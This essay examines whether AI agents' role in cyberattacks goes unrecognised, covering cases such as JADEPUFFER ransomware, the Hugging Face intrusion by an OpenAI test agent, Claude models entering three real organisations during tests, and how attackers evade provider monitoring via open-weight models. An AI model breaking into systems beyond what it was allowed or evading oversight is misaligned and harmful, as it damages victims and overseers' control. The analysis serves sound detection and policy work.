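Mandia's claim that AI's part in an attack would go unrecognised is hard to test, because if he was right there would be no public record of the AI's role. When investigators mistake an agent's work for a human hacker's, their report describes a human hacker. Every publicly known AI-agent attack is therefore one in which somebody recognised the agent. These cases show that recognition is possible, but not how often it fails.

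The claim could still gain support if someone re-examined a break-in that everyone had blamed on people and found that an AI agent had carried it out. It would lose support if a careful review of many old break-ins found hardly any agents. Either finding could come years after the attacks, and only if someone had kept the evidence.

### Cases that came to light late

The closest thing to a reclassified attack in the year after the interview is VoidLink, malicious software for Linux. Check Point's researchers at first believed that "a well-resourced organization" had developed it, according to Calcalist's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*. In January 2026, they concluded in Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) that AI had written almost all of it, probably under one person's direction.

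AI's role in VoidLink was not apparent from the software itself. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) for January and February called the developer's results "indistinguishable from professional team-based engineering". *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of such evidence, explains that the researchers discovered AI's role from internal documents and code they found on the developer's own infrastructure. The case is good evidence that experts can mistake AI's work for a human team's, but it concerns who wrote a tool, while Mandia was talking about who carried out an attack.

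Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a second late discovery, of real but unintended break-ins. Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The earliest incidents date to April 2026, inside the prediction window. Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs after a similar accident at OpenAI.

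Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The models had used basic techniques that human intruders use all the time, such as exploiting weak passwords. For about three months, the only evidence that an agent was responsible was in Anthropic's files, which nobody had read. The incidents don't fulfil Mandia's prediction, because no criminal was involved and nobody was left wondering what had caused them. Still, they are the best evidence so far that an agent can break into a real organisation without anyone there realising it.

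### Three sources of evidence

Provider logs, an AI company's records of what users asked its models to do, are usually the clearest evidence. They can show the user's instructions, the model's responses and how the work was divided between user and model. Anthropic's two disclosures in 2025 came from monitoring its own service. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no provider logs, and one who uses several companies' models leaves each company with only part of the record. Companies also choose what to publish, and Anthropic's test incidents show that a company can hold the evidence for months without looking at it.

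Forensic traces are the code, commands and timings that an intruder leaves behind, mostly on the victim's machines. Investigators can use them whichever model the attacker chose, but they have to infer the agent's role from its behaviour. Neither speed nor AI-written code alone proves that an agent was involved, and many victims never pay for an investigation deep enough to find out. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

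Access to the attacker's own machines can be as revealing as provider logs, and it also works when the attacker runs the model privately. Gambit Security reconstructed the Mexican government thefts this way. But investigators get this access only if the attacker makes a mistake or police seize or copy the machines, as the FBI did in the eBay case.

When attackers use open-weight models, investigators therefore lose the most dependable of the three sources and must rely on inference and luck. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* expects attackers to leave commercial services if private models become about as cost-effective or safeguards become too restrictive, but says they may stay as long as the commercial models are clearly better. The known cases from the prediction window fit that second possibility, but attackers who used private models would have been harder to discover.

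### Egan and Nie's proposed review board

In February 2026, two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a broader version of Mandia's point. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) argued that the US government has "no systematic way" to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities or from conventional methods. They wrote that Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign only because the attackers used a service that Anthropic monitors. They were most worried about Chinese open-weight models, which they estimated were only months behind the best American ones. The makers of those models don't share information with the US government.

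A wrong explanation for a cyber incident can last a long time. When Australia's first online census crashed in 2016, officials and the public speculated about foreign spies. Investigators took months to trace the failure to a poorly built system and an amateur attack. Mandia expected people to miss AI's role in an attack, but in this case they imagined a more sophisticated attacker than there was. Investigators could similarly blame AI for something a person did.

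Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board, modelled on the Cyber Safety Review Board. The earlier board brought officials and company experts together to investigate major incidents, including the 2023 theft of US government email from Microsoft's systems. It had part-time members and no power to compel evidence, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. Egan and Nie want the new board to have full-time experts, dedicated funding and subpoena power, and to publish its findings. They note that existing law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents within 72 hours but doesn't provide for a deep investigation afterwards.

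The proposal suits Mandia's scenario better than the wider problem. Such a board would investigate an attack that left everybody wondering how it happened, and it could demand records from victims, AI companies and the firms that rent out servers. But it couldn't obtain logs that nobody kept, so a privately run model would still leave a gap in the evidence. It would also miss most small attacks, because it would examine only a few major incidents. Egan and Nie predict that the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks will be less visible than the one Anthropic caught. This is plausible, but they offer no count to support it.

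### JADEPUFFER

Several investigations in 2026 suggest instead that AI's role can be recognised, because people outside the AI companies worked out that an agent was involved using only the traces left behind. In July the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that a criminal can demand payment for its return. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER.

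Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, gave four reasons to think an agent had carried out the attack. The attacker's code was full of plain-language notes explaining each step. After one failed login, the attacker tried a fix aimed at the likely cause within 31 seconds. The attacker also acted on text that somebody had planted on the server, which an ordinary scanning program would not have understood. Finally, the payment address in the ransom note matched a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have copied it from its training data. Clark left this last point open because the address also belongs to a working wallet.

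The notes prove only that a model wrote the code. The quick correction is stronger evidence that the model was also running it, since a person would have had to read the error, get new code and run it in half a minute. Clark reported similar corrections throughout more than 600 separate pieces of code, which makes it hard to believe that a person was at the keyboard.

In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said that the model had not acted alone and that a person, apparently an unskilled one, was still directing it. The operator had let the model lock the data without saving the key, so a victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. Walton added that the operator had provided no Bitcoin address of their own. The ransom note did contain an address, but if the model invented it,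 Walton was essentially right.

Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions and didn't know where the agent got the login for its main target, which a person may have supplied. Expel's objection to the claim of full automation is therefore fair, but Expel accepts that an agent carried out the attack. Clark gives no date for the break-in, but he mentions sessions weeks apart and published on 1 July, so part of the operation may have fallen inside the prediction window.

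### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, recognised within days that an AI agent had carried out an attack on its systems in July 2026. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It concluded in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from end to end, taking thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments.

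On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know that the agent had come from an OpenAI test, and could not even tell whether the model was commercial or open-weight. OpenAI didn't know either, and the day after the disclosure it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests of hacking ability. The next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI then announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the intrusion, in a statement quoted in Moyo's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (2026).

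The victim had therefore established that an agent was responsible four days before anyone knew whose it was. OpenAI had better evidence all along but took longer to understand it. One of its monitoring tools had flagged related activity on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked much of its analysis of the attack, because the models could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which many companies would struggle to do at short notice. The agent was also conspicuous. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, about two months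 after the prediction window closed.

### The reports from Google and Unit 42

Google's evidence for what it called the first fully automated attack came at least partly from the attackers' side. According to Otto, its researchers studied the attackers' code and configuration files, and found victims' data on a server the attackers had used. The files showed a system of several agents that went from finding software flaws to exploiting them with no human involved. Russian-language comments suggested who had written it, but Google named no group or state.

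The system combined leading commercial models with models the attackers ran themselves, so no AI company's logs would have recorded the whole attack. It also favoured speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces. Google had still seen nothing like it in September, so the attack probably came too late to fulfil Mandia's forecast. Google's description of the attack as a "first" is also hard to reconcile with Sysdig's claim in July, unless Google shared Expel's doubts about JADEPUFFER or used a stricter definition.

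Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two reports in November 2026. One of them, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), describes intruders who used Cairn, an openly available agent framework. They used it in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got into systems or retrieved data at ten of them, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

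The second report, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), covers campaigns in which agents left "distinct operational traces". There were more than ten between July and September, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). People gained initial access and set the goals, then handed over to an agent. The typical gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds under human control to 1.4 seconds under the agent's. The agents also put headings in their commands and explanatory comments in their code, and in more than half the campaigns they left notes of their reasoning.

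These findings weaken the case that incident responders would miss an agent. A single command may look the same whoever issued it, but a sequence of hundreds can reveal a change of operator. Faisal says identifying the attacker may become harder because agents write new code for each attack, which leaves investigators little to match with earlier cases. All the campaigns in both reports took place after the prediction window.

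### Why the recognised cases may mislead

The agents that investigators recognised were mostly noisy, and some had careless operators or well-equipped victims. An agent that worked slowly for a careful operator, against a company with poor records, would be much less likely to appear in a report. Check Point saw a similar bias in criminals' online forums, where less sophisticated users of AI produced most of the visible activity and more capable users left far fewer traces.

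This makes it risky to generalise from the traces. Faisal reports that every campaign in Unit 42's second study contained the telltale headings. If the researchers used those headings to identify the campaigns, the result was almost guaranteed, and it can't show how many other agents leave no such headings. Alternatively, most agents of this generation may leave obvious traces, whoever runs them. Public cases alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

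A total of recognised campaigns is not enough to work out a recognition rate. Incident responders would also have to publish how many break-ins they had checked for an agent and how often they could not tell whether one was involved. Decoy servers would also help, because their owners can record everything an intruder does. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues propose decoys designed to attract agents and an exchange where AI and cloud companies would pool their warnings. They expect agents' attacks to be far harder to detect than traditional ones.

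Sysdig may already have benefited from a decoy. Its mention of planted text suggests that the first server JADEPUFFER entered was one, though Clark doesn't call it that. But decoys mostly catch attackers who try every exposed machine, so a spy agency that chooses its targets carefully may never touch one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the attacker's choice of model. Suppose that 60 of every 100 agent attacks use models that a company monitors, and that the companies catch half of those, or 30. Investigators then look closely at 15% of the other 70 attacks and recognise the agent in half of the ones they examine, which adds about five. In total, people recognise AI's role in about 35 of the 100 attacks.

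If only 20 of the 100 attacks used monitored models, the companies would catch ten, investigators would recognise about seven of the remaining 90, and the total known would fall to about 17. The public would have trouble telling which of the two cases applied. Seven known attacks would imply about 20 attacks overall in the first case and about 42 in the second.

Most agent attacks go unrecognised in both worlds, as Mandia's claim would suggest. But he was predicting an attack that "everybody's going to look at", which investigators would surely examine. So the last two rows of the table raise the share of attacks that investigators examine to 100% and keep the other assumptions.

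| Invented scenario | Caught by AI companies | Recognised by investigators | Total per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% use monitored models, 15% of the rest investigated | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 20% use monitored models, 15% of the rest investigated | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| 60% use monitored models, all of the rest investigated | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 20% use monitored models, all of the rest investigated | 10 | 45 | 55 |

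On these assumptions, people would recognise the agent in more than half of the prominent attacks, even if most attackers ran their models privately. The result depends heavily on how often investigators recognise an agent. If they did so in only a quarter of the cases they examined, the last two totals would drop to about 48 and 33, and Mandia's "chances are" would be right again. The 2026 investigations suggest that investigators can be good at recognising noisy agents, but nobody has measured how well they recognise quiet ones.
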